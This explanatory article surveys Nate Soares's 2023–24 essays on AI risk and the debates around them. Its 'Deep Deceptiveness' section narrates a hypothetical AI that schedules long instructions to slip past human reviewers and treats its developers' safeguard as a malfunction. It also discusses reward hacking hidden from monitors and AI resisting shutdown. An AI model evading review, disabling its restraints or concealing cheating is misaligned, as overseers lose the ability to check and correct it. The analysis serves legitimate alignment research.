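# Nate Soares's essays on AI risk after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

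## Who Nate Soares is, and what he told AI companies and governments

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. He writes on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum under the name So8res. In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he published essays there arguing that nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, that current methods will not solve this problem in time, and that work towards such AI should stop.

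Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He changed his mind, and around 2003 the group turned to the problem that researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it becomes far more capable. Soares led MIRI through a research push that began in 2017, and in 2020 he judged that it had "largely failed". In October 2023 Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive and Soares became president. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team linked the change to a new strategy of seeking international agreements instead of technical solutions.

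The worry begins with how companies make these systems. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They measure how badly it predicts the next word and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this step a vast number of times is called gradient descent, and it is the standard training method. Later rounds use people's ratings of the model's answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The finished network may write good programs and give sensible moral advice, but its makers cannot tell from the parameters what, if anything, it is trying to achieve. Soares thinks this ignorance is tolerable with a chatbot but would be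 fatal with a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work.

ChatGPT gave the argument a much larger audience. Some of MIRI's staff were surprised by how impressive the underlying models were and by the public reaction. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in an article that was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum, which Bourgon attended, by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

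Nearly all the essays date from 2023. In March, Soares published "Deep Deceptiveness", on why training an AI not to deceive may fail, and comments on a policy statement by OpenAI. In April and May he wrote about whether an AI would share human values or leave humans alive. In October he published an essay on the obstacles to alignment research and a review of AI companies' safety policies. In November he argued that an AI able to complete long tasks will act as if it wants things. He posted little or nothing of this kind in 2024, and most of that year's record is strategy statements by his colleagues at MIRI.

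### OpenAI and the case for gradual release

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published "Planning for AGI and beyond", on how the company meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. He had shown Soares a draft. Soares published his side of the exchange passage by passage, giving Altman's draft (with some parts blacked out at Altman's request), his own comment, the final wording and, in many places, a "blunter follow-up". He added the follow-ups because he suspected his politeness had made a major disagreement look minor.

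Many of the comments are praise. Soares wrote "hooray" beside OpenAI's promise to operate as if the risks were existential. He liked its commitment to assist other projects instead of racing them at the end, and its cap on investors' returns. He even agreed that society neither could nor should stop AGI forever. But he took little comfort from any of this. In blunter notes, he made clear that agreeing with a sentence did not mean believing that the company lived by it, and that OpenAI looked to him to be "on track to get everyone killed". Altman wanted wide access to AGI, which Soares likened to "a nuclear bomb in every household", at least for the early years.

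Soares and Altman disagreed mainly about releasing systems step by step. Altman argued that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so a developer who releases a powerful system all at once has one shot at getting it right. Releasing weaker versions first, he reasoned, lets the developer learn from each one and lets legislators and the public adjust while the stakes are low. Soares answered that this does not help with the one-shot problems he expects. He predicted sharp changes in what AI can do whatever the release schedule, and he suspected Altman of rationalising the "fun/cool work of pushing the capabilities envelope". On the central point, he said he disagreed but did not argue for his view.

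Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, attacked the same policy on different grounds. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to become environmentalist once climate change becomes a real threat. A company aiming for gradual release, he argued, would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Over roughly the previous year, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction, but if the new forecast was right, alignment researchers had eight years instead of twenty.

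He also built better arguments for speed than OpenAI had offered:

- A careful company with a two-year lead should spend it late, when there are dangerous systems to study, and so must keep running now.
- Using up the easy algorithmic gains early leaves later progress dependent on chips, which are slow and conspicuous to buy, so a sudden jump becomes less likely.
- An early accident might frighten governments into acting in time.

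Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, and the alignment researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. Every version of the plan also needs companies to become cautious just when caution would hurt them most. He still advised thanking OpenAI and holding it to its promises. A slower OpenAI could meet most of Alexander's objection but not Soares's, since Soares thinks no number of earlier releases can serve as a rehearsal for the decisive test.

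In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team proposed handing the alignment problem to AI. The team would train models on human feedback, then train models to help people find flaws in AI outputs, and finally use models to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the approach but publicly praised the company for writing a plan down, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Jan Leike, who led the team, welcomed the criticism and defended the plan, partly by arguing that checking research is easier than producing it. He also conceded that most of the team's daily work looked like ordinary machine-learning research, so AI might automate that research in general before it did much for alignment.

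### Three obstacles to alignment research

In October, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* supplied the argument missing from Soares's comments to Altman. Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator, and first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the post. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job, so the trial reveals little about what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament. Developers face the same difficulty with an AI that could overpower them. They can simulate that situation in a laboratory, but whether the simulation resembles the real thing depends on their theory of how the AI thinks, and they can't truly test that theory until a failure can no longer be undone. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything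 anyone could measure, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light.

The physics example also suggests a way to lower the stakes. Newtonian physics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, and Soares likewise favours asking the first powerful AI to do only the least demanding task that would secure the world. The comparison with Bob works only if an AI has something like ambitions, and that premise needs its own defence. The comparison also leaves a good part of Altman's case unanswered, because releases do teach people about misuse, economic disruption, and any fault that weak systems share with strong ones.

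Soares sees a problem with relying on more research before the critical attempt. He thinks most research that helps people aim an AI also helps them make it more powerful, and probably does so sooner. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find a tangle of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it might show them how to point the system at a chosen goal, but well before that it would show them where the system works badly, and somebody would use that knowledge to build a stronger one. He makes the same argument about using AIs as alignment researchers, saying they will be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. Leike had conceded something close to this but drew a more hopeful conclusion.

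Soares had commented on the draft before OpenAI published it in February. He told Altman that researchers would have many years of useful alignment work to do if capabilities work paused, and that they could keep risky findings private. By October he no longer thought it feasible to finish the alignment work first, barring an uncharacteristic theoretical triumph.

One reader answered Soares with the example of the Wright brothers, who built gliders, discovered that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the problem of control once they had a craft capable enough to need it. On this view, it is good that steering and power are entangled, because engineers learn to steer by building. The history fits the claim that the two advance together, but it has no equivalent of the critical first attempt, because others could try again after a glider crashed.

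The remaining obstacle Soares describes is institutional. If governments did halt AI progress, they would then have to decide who may resume. Officials might manage this, he writes, if several teams understood existing systems well enough to write by hand programs that previously only training could produce, and to predict strange failures before anyone observed them. Regulators could then follow a scientific consensus. He instead expects a crowd of applicants, one boasting that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its tests show no ability to deceive yet, and a third that it has set its AIs to inform on one another. None of them would give the answer he considers right, that nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed. The people who want to race ahead have money and status, and an official who cannot name the missing insight will find it hard to keep refusing everyone.

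He concluded that the rallying cry should be closer to "stop entirely" than to a pause for alignment research. He thought humanity should seek the benefits another way, such as uploading, which means running human minds on computers. He said that was dangerous too, but more manageable.

Yudkowsky shares the view that institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected to him that policymakers who cannot judge such work also cannot judge whether MIRI is right about its difficulty, and that MIRI will lose its credibility as soon as somebody announces apparent progress. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the organisation says what it believes and should bear the consequences of its bad predictions. That is honest, but it does not solve the problem Dai raised. Soares's proposal has one practical advantage here, because an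 official who refuses every applicant does not have to choose between rival theories, though somebody must still persuade the official to refuse.

### Advice to governments at the 2023 summit

Before the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, officials asked seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas, which are listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In late October, just before the summit, Soares assessed the requests and the companies' replies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He thought most of the requests were fine but that none was sufficient.

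| What the government asked about | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | No scaling towards smarter-than-human AI is responsible now, but naming conditions for a pause is a first step |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | At least harmless; their main value is that they might show sooner that a shutdown is necessary |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Clearly good |
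| Security, including the protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) | Good; governments should add that the world cannot survive open release of weights indefinitely |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Does no harm |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Good infrastructure, especially if it helps authorities trace everyone who builds AI |
| Research on risks | Off-key, because it suggests that labs can fix each risk as it appears |
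| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Reasonable, but little defence against extinction |
| Controls on training data | Fine, and minor |

Soares mainly objected that AI companies scaled up by default, unless some vaguely described danger stopped them. He wanted them not to scale further unless they could show a need to.

He then named five things that governments should do themselves: set thresholds for the computing power labs use and for the capabilities of their systems, centralise and monitor AI chips, halt the development of better chips indefinitely, set up independent risk assessments, and plan for reaching the brink. Soares had seen few others discuss the last two. For the assessments, he proposed a panel of actuaries, independent of the companies, who would estimate the danger each lab poses separately from the value it offers. Ideally, each lab would immediately pay a matching insurance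 premium to the people it endangers, which in principle means everybody. The plan for the brink would cover what the government does if the leading labs announce that they cannot safely continue while smaller groups are close behind them, a situation that evaluations could easily produce.

Soares deliberately left alignment research off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could evaluate its progress. He recommended funding whole-brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement instead.

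Soares ranked Anthropic's reply first and OpenAI's a close second. DeepMind and Microsoft followed at some distance, then Amazon, with Meta last. Inflection joined too late for him to review. Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, put OpenAI level with Anthropic, DeepMind far above Microsoft, and Amazon only modestly below Microsoft. Soares's draft had placed Microsoft above DeepMind because he thought DeepMind's reply retreated into short-term concerns about bias. He moved DeepMind up slightly after Gray pointed out that its reply mentions a user building a bioweapon, while Microsoft's contains nothing about biological, nuclear or other catastrophes. In the published text, he still credits Microsoft with nearly paying lip service to the right ideals and dismisses DeepMind's policy as platitudes.

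Gray doubted how much anyone can learn from such documents. One company offers up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, but it is hard to know what to conclude from that. He thought people could learn more from companies' track records, which made the actuaries attractive to him. Soares gave every company an F, but said some Fs were much higher than others.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Soares's concern, was pleased with the same summit. He regretted that the final declaration left out existential risk, but he was glad that China had signed it and that two more summits would follow. He also counted the companies' policies among the meeting's most substantial results. He called Soares "the world's toughest crowd". They disagree little about what the policies say, but Mowshowitz was comparing the summit with what diplomacy could have delivered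 that week, while Soares was comparing it with what he thinks survival requires.

### MIRI's strategy and the debate over pacing

MIRI made it official policy to seek an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands it far better. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy was now MIRI's first priority, with communications in support and research third. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and in a poll the previous autumn its researchers had given a median of nine years until AGI. Until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, but it had become less hopeful about a technical solution, and the public's response had raised its hopes for a treaty from very low to low. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in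 print. She thought research was what MIRI did best over the longer run, and she expected more from convincing lab leaders and academics.

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states MIRI's objective as "Shut it Down". Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, feared that ordinary politics would turn any law into a useless compromise, so MIRI would speak bluntly and accept that it might lose some opportunities. As a lesser request, it asked governments and labs to build an "off-switch", meaning enough international control over computing power to halt dangerous work if they ever decide to. MIRI also holds that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, which is consistent with what Soares had told Altman. At the start of 2024, MIRI had only two people on its communications team.

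Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, at first found this baffling. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd (2024) wrote that MIRI's leaders put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, while experienced researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano put it much lower. He warned that the public may ignore both camps if one says alignment is hopeless and the other says it is achievable. As a compromise, he suggested working hard on alignment while slowing AI down, since he saw almost no chance that humanity would give up AI's potential benefits. He also came to think that MIRI's pessimism depends less on the technical problem than on how badly competing people and organisations handle hard problems, and he agreed with MIRI on that point. Soares has similarly denied that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, comparing it to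 mastering any other scientific field. His pessimism comes from the conditions under which people would have to do it.

In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (November 2026), Soares argued that a company that builds superintelligence because it expects to do so more safely than its rivals has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary. He also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company.

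Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had moved some way towards his critics by then. He called in September for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law with outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Soares wants a halt with no end date because he does not believe care is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported keeping state laws and legal liability alongside Amodei's proposed rules, but complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make AI safe.

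## "Deep Deceptiveness": why training an AI not to deceive may fail

A careful developer might penalise a model in training whenever it deceives someone. Soares had the impression that alignment researchers at large AI companies thought this had a decent chance of working. In March 2023 he published *Deep Deceptiveness* to explain why he expected it to fail once an AI became clever enough. He could find no sign that the recent plans of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic recognised the problem. He also warned readers not to conclude that he thinks deception is the central problem in alignment. He chose it as an example of a wider difficulty, which is that developers want a system that is extremely good at finding and using advantages but also want it to leave certain ones alone.

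### The argument

By deceptiveness Soares means an AI's tendency to mislead its operators because doing so serves its objectives. The AI may never have an explicit thought of deceiving anyone. His argument has four premises:

1. Misleading the operators would sometimes help the AI reach its objectives. This is a fact about the AI's situation, and it stays true whether or not the AI ever thinks about it.
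2. A capable AI is good at finding useful facts and acting on them. Much of its capability consists in this.
3. It does so by combining general skills, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in other terms. A combination can exploit the benefits of deception even if no skill in it is deceptive.
4. Developers cannot train away these skills, or the habit of combining them, without crippling the AI.

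If this is right, penalties prevent the obvious forms of deception but leave others possible, and the AI finds more of them as it improves. Soares assumes that a capable AI has persistent objectives, a claim he defended separately that November.

Soares compares training an AI not to deceive with keeping it from learning that the Earth is round. While the AI is weak, its makers can feed it flat-earth texts. Later it learns trigonometry, how shadows work and a map that includes Alexandria and Syene, all for other purposes. It then combines them, as Eratosthenes did, to work out the planet's shape and circumference. Its makers could not have penalised trigonometry without ruining its other work, and they could not have caught an early suspicion that the Earth is round, because there was none. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, but here those steps built up the knowledge from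 which the AI then drew the conclusion all at once.

However, knowing a fact differs from exploiting it. Plenty of bookkeepers know how they could embezzle and never do. Soares thinks that stopping an AI from using an advantage is hard for much the same reasons as stopping it from noticing a truth, but he admits that he offers little defence of this parallel. Most of the later disagreement is about this parallel.

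Two better-known worries lead to a similar conclusion, and Soares accepts both as real obstacles. Developers may lack the tools to read an AI's internal workings, in which case they can penalise deceptive outputs but not the planning behind them. Or they may have such tools, train against whatever the tools detect, and end up with an AI that deceives in ways the tools miss. Smith and Chughtai (2025), two researchers at Google, also point out that testing a deception detector requires clearly labelled examples of models being honest and of models deceiving strategically, which are hard to produce. Soares's argument would hold even if a detector caught every thought about deceiving people, because the AI he describes can mislead its operators without having such a thought.

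"Deceptive alignment" usually refers to an AI that behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will protect its real goals until later. The AI in Soares's main example doesn't do this. Soares had not checked how his use of "deceptiveness" related to "deceptive alignment", and he asked readers not to assume that the two match.

### The laboratory story

This AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards operations that would enhance human brains. People in a biology laboratory carry out the instructions it sends. Its developers have trained it against deceptive outputs, which has left it with an internal mechanism that cuts off thoughts leading towards deception, including any thought about how the operators review its work. The developers have also kept out of its memory every time they interrupted it and threw its instructions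 away, so that it would not learn to treat interruption as failure. They have also taught it to be very careful about accidents that tie up large resources.

Trouble starts when the AI assembles its longest batch of instructions yet. Training has recently rewarded it for reducing a plan to a bare outline and looking for flaws in the outline. When it does this now, it finds in its records that longer instructions bring disproportionately longer delays before the laboratory starts work. The delays occur because people read the instructions and decide whether to discard them, but the AI cannot consider that explanation, and it has no memory of a harmless rejection. It extrapolates the trend and estimates a chance of more than 1 per cent that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.

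So the AI treats the delay like any other obstacle. In one line of reasoning, it tries to shorten the instructions. In another, it compares past batches and finds that unfamiliar instructions cause delays as well as long ones, and that delays vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. The analysis then stalls, because the next thoughts would concern the operators and the mechanism cuts them off. A separate process that monitors the AI's reasoning detects only that useful work has stopped, so it restarts the work, which stalls again.

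The monitoring process then tries translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there, a technique that has done well on other problems. It uses a form the AI already has from its work on strategy games and network routing, a graph, which is a set of points with weighted lines between them and a goal to reach. Some of the points now represent the operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one checks the AI's output. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones.

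That schedule would slip the instructions past the people meant to examine them. The trained aversion did not prevent this because it had never operated on graphs. The developers could try to extend it to graphs, but that might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic.

In Soares's next step, the monitoring process translates the solution back into ordinary terms to see why the direct approach failed. It finds that the AI had all the knowledge it needed, so the problem must be in how the AI thinks about certain topics. The process then starts to correct that thinking, treating the developers' safeguard as a malfunction.

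Soares calls the story fanciful, and he expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and less human. He thinks the point still holds because an AI's thinking has to be organised in some way. To design a new kind of organism on a practical number of computers, it must break the problem down with reusable tools, and a different set of tools would have a different gap. This answers complaints about the story's details, but it doesn't fully establish his point. Even if every flexible set of tools has some gap, how soon an AI would find it and whether anyone would notice depend on details that he declines to predict.

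He gives a simpler case in a footnote. An AI might decide it is not clever enough for a task and write another AI to do it, without copying over its own restraints. Leaving them out is not a deceptive act, so a detector that looks for thoughts about manipulating people would find nothing.

Arun Jose's *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) describes an example from a real computer experiment. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from replicating faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that paused their replication in the test environment and resumed it outside. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, and some slipped through. He solved the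 problem by also tracking replication rates in the main environment and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

The organisms had no thoughts to monitor, so the case shows that deceptive behaviour can arise without deceptive thinking. It gives less support to Soares's third premise, because Ofria's organisms misled him after selection over many generations favoured those that did, whereas the AI in the laboratory puts together a new trick on a single occasion. Jose himself has said the example is not strong evidence about realistic AI systems. He still takes from it the practical lesson that developers should give an AI the goal of not deceiving people instead of merely suppressing thoughts about deceiving them.

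### Two ways out

Soares thinks one solution is to make his first premise false by building an AI that would not advance its objectives by deceiving its operators. Such an AI could check repeatedly whether deception would help it, and the correct answer would always be no. But this requires giving it the right objectives, which is most of the alignment problem.

The other solution is an AI that never happens to combine its skills in a way that exploits deception. Soares thinks people have this in mind when they say honesty will be easy to train. He considers it possible, but only for developers who understand the AI's mind far better than anyone does now. They would probably have to approve the subjects it may think about, receive an alert whenever a new combination of ideas sharply raised its expected success, and employ a large staff of experts to review the alerts. Penalizing deception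 in training does not give developers this understanding or oversight.

On Soares's account, early success in training an AI not to deceive should reassure nobody, because a young AI has only direct routes to deception, and training can block those. He compares this with people who could never stab a hundred civilians in a line-up but might drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, was presumably brought up not to hurt people.

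The warning is reasonable, but if good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence that stronger ones will behave well, it is hard to say what result would show that Soares is wrong. His argument does imply that a trained aversion to deception should tend to break down when a capable model has the same incentive to deceive in an unfamiliar form, and researchers could check this without waiting for a catastrophe.

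### Would researchers really just penalise deception?

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, read a draft and doubted that Soares had chosen the right target. He thought most people who want non-deceptive AI would train it to report faithfully on its own internal workings. He also saw the story as a case of an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC already knew about.

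Soares replied that he had met researchers at major labs who seemed to think a simple penalty might work. He expected honest reporting to run into similar trouble, because an AI trained only shallowly to report honestly may stop doing so as it grows more capable. He thought the AI would understand its own workings well enough but not care about reporting them. He said the essay was not a criticism of ARC's own research, and that a solution to ARC's problem that worked in the worst case would teach people something about his.

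Xu then asked why the nearest strategy that escapes the aversion should be something as exotic as a search through a graph. Soares called it a fine question and left it open. The answer matters because if an AI's first ways around its training are mundane, ordinary testing will probably reveal them while the AI is still weak and its developers can learn from them. Soares's pessimism depends on at least some workarounds staying out of the AI's reach until it is dangerous.

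A commenter on the essay proposed a more ambitious safeguard. An AI might be averse both to deceptive plans and to plans for getting around that aversion, and might translate each proposal back into plain terms before judging it. The graph trick would then fail. Soares would presumably ask how developers could keep such a check up to date with every new abstraction the AI invents. The commenter was unsure too, but hoped that early and careful training might manage it.

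### Can an AI want to be honest?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, thought the AI in the story was doomed because it applied all its intelligence to the engineering problem and none to being honest. Its honesty was only a set of reflexes, and a clever enough system will find ways around reflexes. Byrnes suggested giving it a reflectively endorsed desire to act with integrity, one it would want to keep after examining it. If that desire were about as strong as the desire to finish the work, the AI would look for ways its own plans might mislead someone, and count finding and removing one as a success.

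He did not claim to know how to produce such a desire. Rewards and penalties might or might not do it. Nearly everyone finds eating ice cream rewarding, yet some people embrace their taste for it while others regard it as an urge to resist. He did describe how a penalty could lead a person to form a desire about their own desires. A person who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Because wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, they come to dislike the thought of wanting to touch it too.

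Another commenter, siding with Soares, replied that deception takes countless forms, unlike the single simple act of touching a hot stove, and that developers could penalize only the crude signs of it they were able to specify. To turn the resulting flinches into a considered commitment, the AI would first have to work out what they were about. The AI in the story examines itself in this way, and the commenter expected the same result, with the AI treating its flinches as obstacles to the engineering.

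Byrnes saw no reason why engineering should win over honesty. Each makes the other harder, so the conflict looks symmetrical unless one desire is stronger or arrived earlier. To show that two competing desires can last, he described an agent whose utility is log(A) + log(B), where A and B measure its success at two aims. If success at each aim is proportional to the effort spent on it, and total effort is fixed, the agent does best by dividing its effort equally. As either A or B approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the agent would never abandon either aim or alter itself to stop caring about it.

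The example refutes any claim that one desire must always override the other, but it does not describe an honest AI. An agent that trades honesty against engineering will give up a little honesty when the engineering gain is large enough, and the story describes such a case. Byrnes would need a desire for honesty that is much harder to outweigh than a term in a sum of logarithms.

The commenter also argued that training an AI to avoid deception is much harder than training it to invent a device, because "do not deceive" rules out a vast and irregular class of actions rather than specifying a concrete result and leaving the method open. A set of n possible actions has 2ⁿ subsets, each a possible category, so no realistic amount of data can pick out one category unless the learner is already biased towards it. Nobody can define deception precisely, which suggests that it may not be an easily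 learned category.

A third participant objected that this reasoning would rule out all machine learning, since nobody can define poetry either, yet language models write it. The commenter replied that models learned poetry as a by-product of predicting text. They added that mistakes about borderline cases of poetry are harmless, whereas borderline cases of deception are where a powerful system would do damage. This explains why a small error about deception matters more, but it doesn't show that models will fail to learn the concept. People do learn it, even though they aren't always honest.

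Byrnes accepted part of the case against him. He agreed that an AI that dislikes deception may also dislike asking whether its plan is deceptive, much as people avoid looking for reasons why they are wrong. Rewarding honesty might therefore work better than punishing dishonesty. He also conceded that a penalty for deceiving looks the same to the AI as a penalty for getting caught. That could lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. Byrnes thought the penalty scheme was a bad plan, and defended only the claim that nobody had shown it must fail.

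Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case for optimism in the essay *AI is easy to control* in late November 2023. They argued that engineers can inspect and change every parameter of a neural network, and that gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together, so it would tend to break up any part of the network devoted to a secret plot and repurpose it for something more useful. They also thought that human values are simple enough, and common enough in training data, for a model to learn them before it becomes dangerous.

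Soares answered within days in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, after only skimming their essay, he said. He wrote that having an AI's parameters is very different from understanding them. He had always accepted that an AI would learn what people value, but he doubted that it would care. The point about secret plots also doesn't apply to the AI in his laboratory story, which has no machinery for plotting, only a graph search that is useful for other tasks. Belrose and Pope's argument about the order of learning is stronger. If a model acquires something like a real concern for honesty before it acquires the flexible skills Soares worries about, those skills will develop in a mind that already has a reason not to use them to deceive. Byrnes had likewise said that it matters which desire comes first.

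### Later evidence on training against deception

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This supports the familiar worry that training may only hide misbehaviour. It is less relevant to Soares's own argument, in which the AI has no such intention to hide.

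Anthropic has tried something close to what Byrnes recommended. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which it also uses in training. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. Anthropic hopes the model will adopt the values as its own. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to look at what it does in new situations where honesty has disadvantages, because a model that had only learned to recite the reasons would answer most questions about them the same way.

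The constitution also tells Claude to put safety above its other values when they conflict, because training may have given it flawed values without anyone noticing. Safety here chiefly means not undermining human oversight. This would allow developers to correct a model whose idea of honesty is slightly wrong. But the willingness to accept correction has to come from training too. Byrnes joked in 2023 that an AI might accept corrections to its desire to be corrected only if that desire needed none. He thought the joke was oversimplified but partly true.

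## Whether an AI that completes long tasks must act as if it wants things

Soares's argument about deception assumes that a capable AI has lasting objectives. By late 2023, language models seemed to count against this. ChatGPT could explain how to run a company but showed no sign of wanting to, and critics asked when those who had expected goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares replied that November in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a short essay that he called vague. He pointed out that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought the lack of wanting and the weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

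### What Soares means by wanting

An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense. In an example Soares borrowed from Yudkowsky, a blender does not want to blend apples, but people might start to describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

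The definition does not refer to feelings or to the mechanism inside the system. It makes wanting a matter of degree, since a system may cope with few obstacles or with many, and the degree depends on which obstacles one counts. One reader objected that a chess program does nothing when somebody tips over the board or swaps the pieces, because it does not represent the game as something happening in a room. Soares thinks the difference between a chess program and an agent acting in the wider world is one of degree and is shrinking. Still, the chess program shows that a system can plan superbly in one domain without any persistence outside it.

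Soares makes three claims, and they need different support:

1. An AI that succeeds at long tasks in the real world will want things in the behaviorist sense. Soares finds this almost tautological.
2. What it wants need not be what its makers trained it or asked it to pursue. He admits that he gives even less argument for this.
3. It will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. He infers this from the other two.

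### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

A project that lasts for months will run into unforeseen problems. An AI that changed its goal at every obstacle would seldom achieve the one it started with, so a successful AI has to understand each obstacle, find a way around it and resume pursuing its original goal. Soares thinks evolution gave humans lasting wants for this reason. For example, people who want a good meal will look for other food when their usual prey dies out.

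Byrnes thought this was correct but not new. He described two reactions to the observation that language models do not pursue distant goals by themselves. People who worry about AI are relieved, while investors who hope for an AI that can found and run companies as well as Jeff Bezos are disappointed. Engineers are working to satisfy the investors, and if they succeed, the relief will no longer be justified.

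Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, thought Soares had overstated the connection between completing long tasks and wanting things. A model may be good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. Christiano would test this by asking the same model about Y. If its advice on Y is equally good, the model is skilled at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and the user can apply that skill to a new goal by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk depend on goals that people can neither choose nor test for. He accused Soares of switching between a weak sense of wanting, which covers any system that adapts to obstacles, and a strong one, in which the AI would undermine its operators' safety measures.

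Soares had argued earlier that nobody can get a complete long-term plan from an AI and then switch the AI off, because the plan would be too big. A biologist chooses each experiment based on the last result, so a plan written in advance has to branch. If every experiment has ten possible results, a plan covering 20 experiments in a row has 10²⁰ branches, and a surprising result may force the biologist to rethink the theory behind all the later experiments. So in practice the AI must either supply a plan that includes running a reasoner or take in new observations and output one step at a time. Either way, developers still have to align something that keeps reasoning as the work goes on.

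Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought people could just ask the AI again at each step. He imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person reviews each hour of its actions and rates how promising they look. Training on those ratings might make the AI want the reviewer's approval for the next hour, or something else short-term. Its managers would have the six-month goal, and the AI would be like an employee who thinks only about today's instructions. He conceded that an AI trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but he thought nobody had shown that the difference would be large.

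Another reader tried to defend Soares by considering the whole system, not just the model. Developers surround a language model with software, called a scaffold, that prompts it for a plan, carries out a step, reports the result and prompts it again. The model may be indifferent to the outcome while the whole system keeps returning to the same goal. Harder tasks also give developers a reason to let the system overcome more obstacles without help. This defense saves Soares's first claim but makes it much less alarming, because the goal comes from a prompt that a person wrote and can rewrite.

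Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was content with that result. He thought an AI's wants could be real and still be visible and controllable. He also thought people should settle whether capable AIs will have wants before arguing over whether operators can see and choose them. Greenblatt answered that engineers had designed the goal-seeking part of the 2023 agents themselves and could read the model's intermediate reasoning. He expected this advantage to disappear if most of an agent's ability depended on reinforcement learning. AI companies have since relied much more on that kind of training, so the agents of 2023 are weak evidence about those of 2026.

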